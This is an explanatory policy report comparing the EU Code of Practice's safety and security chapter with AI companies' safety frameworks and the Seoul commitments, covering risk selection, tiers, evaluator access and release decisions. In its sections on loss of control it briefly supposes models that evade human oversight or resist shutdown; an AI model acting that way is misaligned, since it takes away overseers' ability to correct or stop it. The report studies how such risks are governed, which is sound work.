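# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI compared with company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

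## The Seoul commitments, the company frameworks and the drafting of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all such developers. The third, on safety and security, is for the few that build the most advanced models. It sets out how they should assess and limit large-scale risks such as biological attacks or cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. From here on, "the Code" means this third chapter unless stated otherwise.

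Before the Code was published in 2025, several AI companies had already published policies on severe risks, and sixteen companies had signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company that has such a policy and has kept the Seoul pledge may well think it has done most of what the Code requires. To judge whether it has, it helps to know what each document commits a company to and how much of the older material the Code's drafters used.

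### Company frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. No law required them to. Each company chose which dangers to test for, what level of model capability would require action, and what that action would be, and each can rewrite its policy.

Under all three policies, if a model can do X, the company applies safeguard Y before going further. In Anthropic's policy, for example, X is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Y is a stricter set of protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People in the field call such a level of ability a capability threshold. This approach lets a company put off expensive safeguards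 until there is evidence that it needs them. It also relies heavily on the tests, since an ability they miss will not trigger any safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compares company policies with the Code in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The comparison records the versions of those policies that applied in November 2025.

| Company | Framework | First published | Version in November 2025 |
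|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.0 (22 September 2025) |

Companies revise these frameworks often, so anyone judging one in late 2026 should first check the version number and date on the company's own site rather than rely on this table.

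### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text, archived by AGORA (2024), names sixteen organisations. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the official list.

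The signatories promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. They also promised to hold themselves accountable for this by assigning roles and resources inside the company, and to be suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments.

The central pledge is in the first outcome. Each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them. It will continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

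The promise is strong on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate", and the text provides for no penalties or inspections.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Three leading developers already had such a document, and the pledge in effect extended the practice to the whole industry. Compliance was uneven. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It names twelve companies with a published framework and six organisations that had made the pledge but published none. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Mistral AI, one of the six, has also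 signed the Code, which requires a framework from developers whose models fall within its scope.

### The Code's legal basis and its signatories

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 gives the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" four duties. They must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Article 55 does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable.

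The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who drafted the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties for such models. Their statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* warns that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and urges the European Commission to update it.

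Article 56 provides for codes of practice that detail how to meet such duties, and it requires the codes to take international approaches into account. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it some other way. The duties in Article 55 apply to both, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Code does not fully protect signatories, because all three drafts stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

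According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 was about right, a fair number of those signatures probably matter only for transparency and copyright. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, although it had joined the Seoul pledge and has its own framework. Nine of the original sixteen Seoul companies have accepted the safety chapter, while G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have not.

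What a signatory takes on is mainly a procedure, which it must complete at least once before it places a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model, including four that every signatory must assess.
2. It analyses each of them, using tests of the model and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, by criteria that it has set out and justified in its own framework.
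4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again from the first step.

The company then justifies its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

### Three drafts in five months

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and required that they have no financial interests in the matter. A public consultation held before they began received 427 submissions. The first draft, published in November 2024, received 354 survey responses, and the second, published in December, received 336. The third followed on 11 March 2025, according to *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by CADE (2025), a digital policy project. The final text was due on 2 May and appeared ten weeks late. By then, according to the European Commission's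 questions and answers about the Code, more than 1,400 people had taken part, and the process had included over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The chairs led a series of workshops specifically for AI developers. Some results of company pressure are easy to trace in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where the chairs explained their changes in boxes. The first draft would have required developers to give the AI Office the same risk reports they used for their internal decisions. The chairs dropped this requirement after respondents objected that it was onerous, and conceded that it might lead legal departments to demand approval before staff could research a risk. Developers also feared that submitting a Model Report would amount to asking for permission to release, so the chairs clarified that the report was due on the day of release,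 not before.

Working Group 2, chaired by Matthias Samwald with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, was responsible for risk assessment. The second draft lists four commitments under that heading: risk identification, risk analysis, risk evaluation and evidence collection. It puts the decision whether to release a model under technical risk mitigation, which was the responsibility of Working Group 3, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The list of systemic risks and the general rules for frameworks and Model Reports come before any group's heading. The final chapter puts the release decision in the same commitment as the judgement of acceptability, and the chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 are jointly responsible for the chapter. It is therefore safer to credit Working Group 2 with the method of assessment than with the Code's rules on release.

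### Borrowing and resemblance

The drafts give some support to the view that this group wrote down what the leading companies already did. In the second draft, the chairs listed "industry best practice" and the experience of AI developers among their influences, along with the research literature, international approaches and existing EU codes such as the one on disinformation. The two industry items were not in the equivalent passage of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and they remained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But a list that broad is weak evidence about the origin of any particular rule.

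The drafters' principles also included the kind of conditional that is central to the company frameworks. To illustrate how obligations could be proportionate to risk, the drafters suggested "if-then" requirements: if a developer finds that its model has capability X, it puts mitigations Y in place and tracks them with performance indicators Z. They gave no source for this example, which appeared in the first draft but was gone by the third, along with the performance indicators. A signatory's framework must still describe which mitigations the company would need at each level of risk.

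Explicit references are much rarer. The second draft has one to the Seoul commitments, in Measure 13.4 of Working Group 3's part. Signatories were to disclose whether outsiders such as governments have any input into decisions on development and release, "in alignment with existing international commitments such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The drafters cited the eighth and last paragraph of those commitments, so the borrowing is documented. Measure 1.1 of the final chapter contains much the same duty without the reference to Seoul.

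Working Group 2 cited four international texts as examples in the second draft's considerations for choosing systemic risks: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and a paper from the OECD. It did not cite the Seoul commitments there, which is not very surprising, since they contain no list of risks to draw on.

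No company framework appears by name in the risk sections of the first two drafts or in the final chapter. The Commission's questions and answers mention neither the frameworks nor Seoul. The chairs' closing statement refers to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models the Code covers, but does not mention that all three developers had frameworks.

For risk identification, analysis and evaluation, the drafters pointed to a different model. They explained in the second draft that their main aim in these commitments was to "align closely with existing standards in risk management". The requirement that risk assessment be "conducted systematically, iteratively, and collaboratively" matches ISO 31000, the general risk-management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization, almost word for word, and the three steps come in the same order.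 Engineers and insurers were working this way long before anyone wrote a policy on dangerous AI models. On this evidence, Working Group 2 took the basic structure of its method from ordinary risk management, and AI companies' practice supplied at most some of the detail.

Other similarities are hard to attribute to chance, although nobody has documented them as borrowing. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds at which risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The first draft of the Code called for a tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The drafters very probably consulted the Seoul text, though they did not cite it in that passage. In the same passage, they asked the public whether a standard for such tiers was already emerging.

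*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. For each safety measure in the third draft, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. This can help a company see how much more it has to do. The passages are evidence of overlap, but they cannot settle the matter either, because the overlap has more than one possible cause.

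One of those causes is that companies may have copied the Code. Every framework version in the table above is later than the third draft, and Google DeepMind's is later than the final text. By August 2025, METR had released a model framework for developers to adapt, based primarily on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of company policies (METR, 2025). Showing that a rule came from industry would require finding it in a framework from before November 2024.

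Company practice is more firmly established in the final chapter's glossary than in its drafting history. The glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Because the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, a company cannot rely on having matched its competitors in July 2025. The standard rises whenever those competitors, or the researchers ahead of them, improve.

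## Deciding which risks to assess

The Code's later steps, such as testing for a risk and setting limits on it, apply only to risks that a signatory has identified. Measure 2.1 therefore requires every signatory to assess four specified systemic risks and to search for others that its own model could pose. Measure 2.2 then requires the signatory to develop scenarios for each risk it has identified. Company frameworks resemble the assessment of specified risks much more than the search for others, so a company that relies on its existing framework is most likely to fall short on the search.

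### The four specified risks and the open search

The European Commission's final text describes the four specified risks roughly as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or use.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
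- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory has to analyse each of these risks and then show that it is acceptable, even if its model seems harmless in that respect.

In the open search, the company first lists risks that could stem from its model under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. It must also consider what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, along with relevant information from the AI Office.

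It then examines the nature of each risk on the list. Under Appendix 1.2, a risk must meet all three parts of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, the first being that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Six further characteristics, such as harm that arrives quickly or is hard to reverse, only strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a risk that much weaker models pose to the same degree would presumably not qualify, however serious it is.

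The company also looks at where each risk could come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources in three groups. Fourteen are capabilities, meaning things the model can do, such as planning over long periods or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, meaning things it tends to do, such as showing discriminatory bias or making up information. The other thirteen are affordances and similar circumstances, such as the model's access to tools, the number of its users and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. None of these is a systemic risk by itself, but they help the company work out which conditions would have to combine to cause harm. For example, a persuasive model could do more harm with a hundred million users than with a thousand.

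Chatbots that flatter their users illustrate how a developer might decide which risks to assess. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, point out that conversations with such models have in some cases led to delusions and self-harm. Public mental health is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the developer of a popular chatbot should include it in its list of possible risks. Under Appendix 1.3, the developer would then consider the model's ability to persuade, any tendency to use that ability harmfully, and the number of users. It is harder to decide whether the harm is specific to the most advanced models. If older chatbots lead to the same delusions, the developer has an argument for leaving the risk out, but that argument fails if the harm depends on a newer model's skill at adapting to one person over months of conversation. The developer makes this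 judgement itself, but it must keep a record of the key decisions in its assessment and show it to the AI Office on request.

Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk and lets the company decide how many to write and in how much detail. The European Commission's third draft was stricter. It required at least one scenario per risk, including the sources of the risk and the pathway from the model to the harm, and companies had to consider negligent, reckless and deliberate misuse. For cyber offence, such a scenario might describe the steps a criminal group takes from finding a flaw in hospital software to shutting the hospital down, and note where the model helped. Signatories would benefit from following the third draft's standard, because their later risk modelling has to build on these scenarios.

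### From six mandatory risks to four

The mandatory list became shorter during the drafting, while the duty to look for other risks eventually became stronger.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Optional |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | An invitation to draw on a further list |
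| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Mandatory only if reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | A structured search, mandatory for every model |

The first draft of the Code asked the public what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. The second draft gave its own criteria and moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight. Its stated reason was that models able to do such research could greatly accelerate it and lead to unpredictable new models.

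The second draft based some of its selection tests on the Act's definition and others on the nature of the harm, such as its speed. Three more were "practice-oriented". The "coverage" test required sufficient recognition of the risk in major international frameworks, such as the four texts mentioned earlier, which include the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Another test was whether a model developer is in a position to assess the risk. The "established practice" test required existing work by some developers, the scientific community or others showing that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

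"Established practice" is the clearest sign in the drafts that company practice helped to determine the list. But it is a weak test, because academic work alone could satisfy it and because it concerns whether anyone can measure a risk, not whether companies consider the risk important. The drafters used these tests to choose a list that included large-scale discrimination, although none of the three leading developers had a category for it in the frameworks compared below.

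In the third draft, the drafters moved discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". They explained that they had narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said the risks they had left out were serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act and by other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms. In the same draft, they deleted the practice-oriented tests, saying these might change over time and depend on each signatory's situation.

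The final text has the same four mandatory risks, but a signatory must now search for others even if it foresees none. Appendix 1.4 still singles out the four, and a signatory must define measurable risk tiers for them. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Torchio and Goodger welcome the result, but they go too far when they write that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks.

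### The risks that companies track

The Seoul commitments refer to severe risks in general and leave each company to choose its own categories. A table by the Future of Life Institute lists the Code's relevant measures next to summaries of companies' published frameworks. It covers eight companies, but the Institute found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Institute links to the documents but does not explain how it selected or checked the passages, and it does not judge whether any framework meets the Code. The table is best used as a guide to what to look up in the frameworks themselves.

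The next table rearranges the Institute's entries for three signatories. They describe the versions in force in November 2025.

| In the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CBRN weapons | Biological and chemical: tracked. Nuclear and radiological: under research | CBRN misuse |
| Cyber offence | Cyber operations, under evaluation | Cybersecurity: tracked | Cyber misuse |
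| Harmful manipulation | Considered and left out | No category | Harmful manipulation |
| Loss of control | No separate category | Long-range autonomy: under research | Misalignment, exploratory |
| Automated AI research (a source of risk) | Autonomous AI research and development | AI self-improvement: tracked | Machine-learning research and development |

All three companies cover weapons and cyber-attacks in some form, but several of the other risks they list are provisional. The Code requires signatories to fully analyse each of its four specified risks before release, so they cannot leave any of them at the research stage.

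The companies disagree most about manipulation. Anthropic consulted experts and concluded that the persuasive abilities of models were "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the final Code was published. The Code's drafters had required companies to assess some form of manipulation since the first draft, so they were not simply copying an industry consensus on this risk. Google DeepMind may have added the category because of the Code, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

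The three companies each treat automated AI research as a separate category. The Code instead lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities in Appendix 1.3, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as one way loss of control may come about. A company therefore cannot simply submit its AI research category as its assessment of loss of control. For example, a model could greatly speed up research and still follow instructions, and another could resist being shut down but be little help with research. The signatory has to explain how research ability might lead to people losing control, and also consider routes that involve no research.

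### The objection about fundamental rights

Some critics think the drafters paid too much attention to the dangers that large AI companies like to discuss. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, objected in its comment on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), that speculative risks were over-represented and that the list of risks followed large developers' definitions. That draft still required developers to assess the risk of discrimination. After the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, criticised the list in more detail in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), but it blamed a narrow reading of the AI Act rather than company practice.

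CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Because a model covered by these rules has already crossed the threshold for systemic risk, CDT saw little sense in asking again whether each risk stems from the model's most advanced capabilities. Developers build many applications on such a model, so it can spread existing harms more widely than before.

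The drafters' reading is closer to the wording of the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The definition then lists reach and effects on fundamental rights as ways such a risk can have a significant impact, and these do not replace that requirement. Recital 110 supports CDT's reading, but a recital cannot override the article it helps interpret.

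CDT also made an argument based on the drafters' test, citing research in which larger models became more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understood the dialect better. If that holds more widely, discrimination can grow with capability. But under the final text, growth with capability is only a contributing characteristic. A signatory could reply that weaker models are prejudiced too, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. To rebut this, critics would need evidence of a kind of discrimination that only leading models make possible.

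CDT is more convincing when it disputes the claim that other laws already deal with these harms. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Most of the AI Act's protections apply to finished AI systems, and a company that builds a system on someone else's model can do little about bias inside that model. These gaps in EU law weaken the drafters' second reason for taking discrimination off the list, though they do not change the definition of systemic risk.

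CDT was writing about the third draft, from March, and the final text addresses part of its complaint. Every signatory must now consider discrimination and privacy in the open search. The drafters also added the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights to Appendix 1.3. Torchio and Goodger want discrimination added to Appendix 1 at the next review, due by 2027. Appendix 1 already lists it as an example, so the change that would matter is making it a fifth specified risk.

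There is little evidence that company practice caused the removal. Assessing discrimination was mandatory in the draft that had the "established practice" test and stopped being mandatory in the draft that dropped the test. The drafters gave legal reasons for the change. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, so some influence is possible, and the shorter list is closer to what companies already track. For people worried about fundamental rights, much now depends on whether signatories take the open search seriously.

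### How a framework can fail this step

A framework with no process for identifying risks beyond the four specified ones fails Measure 2.1, even if it names all four and defines each in the Code's own words. Someone checking a framework should see whether it describes how the company compiles a wider list of risks across the five types and decides which of those risks are systemic.

The Future of Life Institute's evidence suggests that the frameworks of 2025 were weak at identifying new kinds of risk. Anthropic's had no specific measures for finding them before release, although the company did have adversarial testing and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's framework mentioned similar programmes. These are useful but a poor substitute for looking for new kinds of risk, because an outsider paid to get round a model's safeguards is unlikely to report that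 the model concentrates economic power. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, but it attributed its existing choice of areas to "early research" and described no formal method.

The Institute classes these entries as unknown risks, but the search required by the Code is broader. Signatories must also consider known risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

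OpenAI probably came closest of the three, with a structured process for deciding which capabilities could lead to severe harm. But it defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most harms to privacy, free expression or democratic elections would fall below that threshold and be excluded before anyone examined them closely. The Code requires only a "significant impact" on the EU market and sets no figure, so a signatory with a threshold as high as OpenAI's needs a separate search with a lower one.

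Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had a more developed process in some respects. It held workshops with outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designed new assessments when they found any. Its framework also included written risk scenarios, whereas the Future of Life Institute found no lists of scenarios in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Meta looked only for catastrophic outcomes, which leaves out much of what Appendix 1.1 covers.

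A framework text published by METR (2025) includes both parts of Measure 2.1. It lists the four specified risks and adds a duty to identify "any additional systemic risks specific to the model's capabilities". A company could easily copy that sentence. The Code requires only a high-level description of the process in the framework, but the company must also carry out the search for each model. Someone who reads only the published framework can therefore see whether it describes a search process, but not whether the company has used it. To check that, the AI Office has to look at the Model Report and the company's records.

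## Analysing a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

Once a signatory has identified its systemic risks and written scenarios for them, Commitment 3 requires it to work out how serious each risk is. Commitment 4 then requires it to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The leading AI companies already did something close to this second step, because their frameworks tied safeguards to capability thresholds. The Code's biggest additions are that signatories must let independent evaluators examine their models and must justify each release to a regulator.

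### From a scenario to an estimate

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the analysis has five elements. A developer worried about the hospital attack described earlier might go through them like this:

1. It gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models.
2. It tests the model with state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended ones in which testers look for abilities nobody predicted.
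3. It models the risk by tracing the path from the model's abilities to the shutdown of the hospital.
4. It estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
5. After release, it monitors how people use the model and whether the estimate still holds.

Under the Code, the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a percentage range set against damage in euros. This flexibility makes the duty easier to meet, but an outsider can do little to check a rating of "moderate".

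The rules on independent evaluators are much more specific. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable model version, to that version's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or train its models on their tests without permission. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. A signatory does not have to give this access for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. If no independent evaluator took part in a signatory's own testing, it must explain why in its Model Report.

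### Tiers, margins and the release decision

The systemic risk tiers that a signatory defines must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the highest tier has to add another. The company may still release a model that has reached a tier if it judges the risk acceptable once the safeguards for that tier are in place. It must justify that judgement for each risk and for all the risks together.

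The company also has to add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, safeguards that fail, and abilities that improve after the assessment, for example because someone connects the model to better tools. If tests place a model just below a tier, the company may have to treat it as if it had reached that tier.

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The rule therefore also applies to models that a company keeps in-house.

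The Model Report contains the company's justification for judging the risk acceptable, the safety margins, and the conditions under which the justification would fail. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

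### What companies already did

Thresholds tied to safeguards are older than the Code. In August 2024, three months before the Code's first draft, METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for its first comparison. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve had deployment safeguards, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic has stated that the frameworks required by the Code "build upon" its own policy. It has an interest in taking the credit, but the dates for thresholds are consistent with its claim.

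The Code's requirement that risk tiers be measurable is less common in company frameworks. Most of the twelve companies describe their thresholds in words, and METR names only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. The Code does not define "measurable", so a qualitative threshold might qualify if the company specifies which test results would show that a model has crossed it.

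Two recent documents allow a comparison of the other elements with current practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarises the framework the company adopted under the Code.

| Element of the Code | Seoul commitments | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
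| Thresholds tied to safeguards | Yes, set by each company | Yes, but many of the safeguards are recommendations to the industry | Yes, except for manipulation |
| Estimate of risk | Companies assess risks; no format given | Remaining risk for each threat and overall | Probability and severity for three of the four specified risks |
| Safety margin | None | No fixed buffer | "Appropriate" margins |
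| Forecast of the next tier | Companies monitor how close models are to thresholds | None required | None in the public summary |
| Independent evaluators | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Outside review of some risk reports | The company "may" seek outside input |
| Report to a regulator at release | None | None; public risk reports every three to six months | Model Report, as the Code requires |

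Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 follows the same basic pattern, with thresholds that the company calls "critical capability levels".

Two of these elements had precedents in company practice. OpenAI was rating risks before the drafting of the Code began. It rated its o1-preview model, released in September 2024, "medium" for biological threats, which is the sort of qualitative score the Code accepts. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The first draft of the Code appeared a month later, and the final text requires a safety margin but does not specify its size.

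The same revision is a weaker precedent for the Code's requirement on forecasts. In it, Anthropic began to require informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models' performance. The Code requires each company to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and to state the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution.

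The Code's clearest additions are access for independent evaluators on fixed terms and an unredacted report to a public authority. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some form of accountability, but a company that promises oversight by its own board, or by reviewers it selects, can change the terms of that oversight.

### Promises to pause, and what rivals do

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares Measure 4.2 with companies' own rules for such decisions, and the institute's table on risk treatment does the same for safeguards. Both tables use version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and are out of date on this subject.

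In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

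Anthropic's current policy makes its duty to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, the company will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. It may also go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

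OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. The test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and competitors' carelessness does not reduce those risks. A signatory that found its risks unacceptable but released the model anyway, because competitors had done the same, would breach the Code. The weak point is Measure 4.1, which lets each company write its own acceptance criteria. A company could try to define an acceptable risk as one that adds little to the risk from models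 already on the market. It would then have to convince the AI Office that this criterion ensures acceptable risk even when the whole market is dangerous, which seems hard.

In one place, though, the Code relaxes a duty because of other developers' models. A model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, presumably because thieves would gain little from stealing it.

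None of this shows that Anthropic is in breach of the Code. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company addresses legal requirements that go further in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California's SB 53. The Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not be the right document for checking Anthropic's compliance with the Code.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

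On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its own capability threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

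Under Anthropic's definition, a company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition applies only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, and if it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase and that progress will accelerate further.

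"Double" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If a year at the baseline rate brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 9-fold. A year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR investigated whether this was happening. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their estimates, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), were:

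- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4.
- AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though METR was very unsure of this.

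If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, AI contributed about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. AI alone would then have raised the rate to roughly 1.7 times the baseline. That can still satisfy Anthropic's definition, which requires automation to explain much of a doubling, not all of it. This is less well supported for open-ended work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

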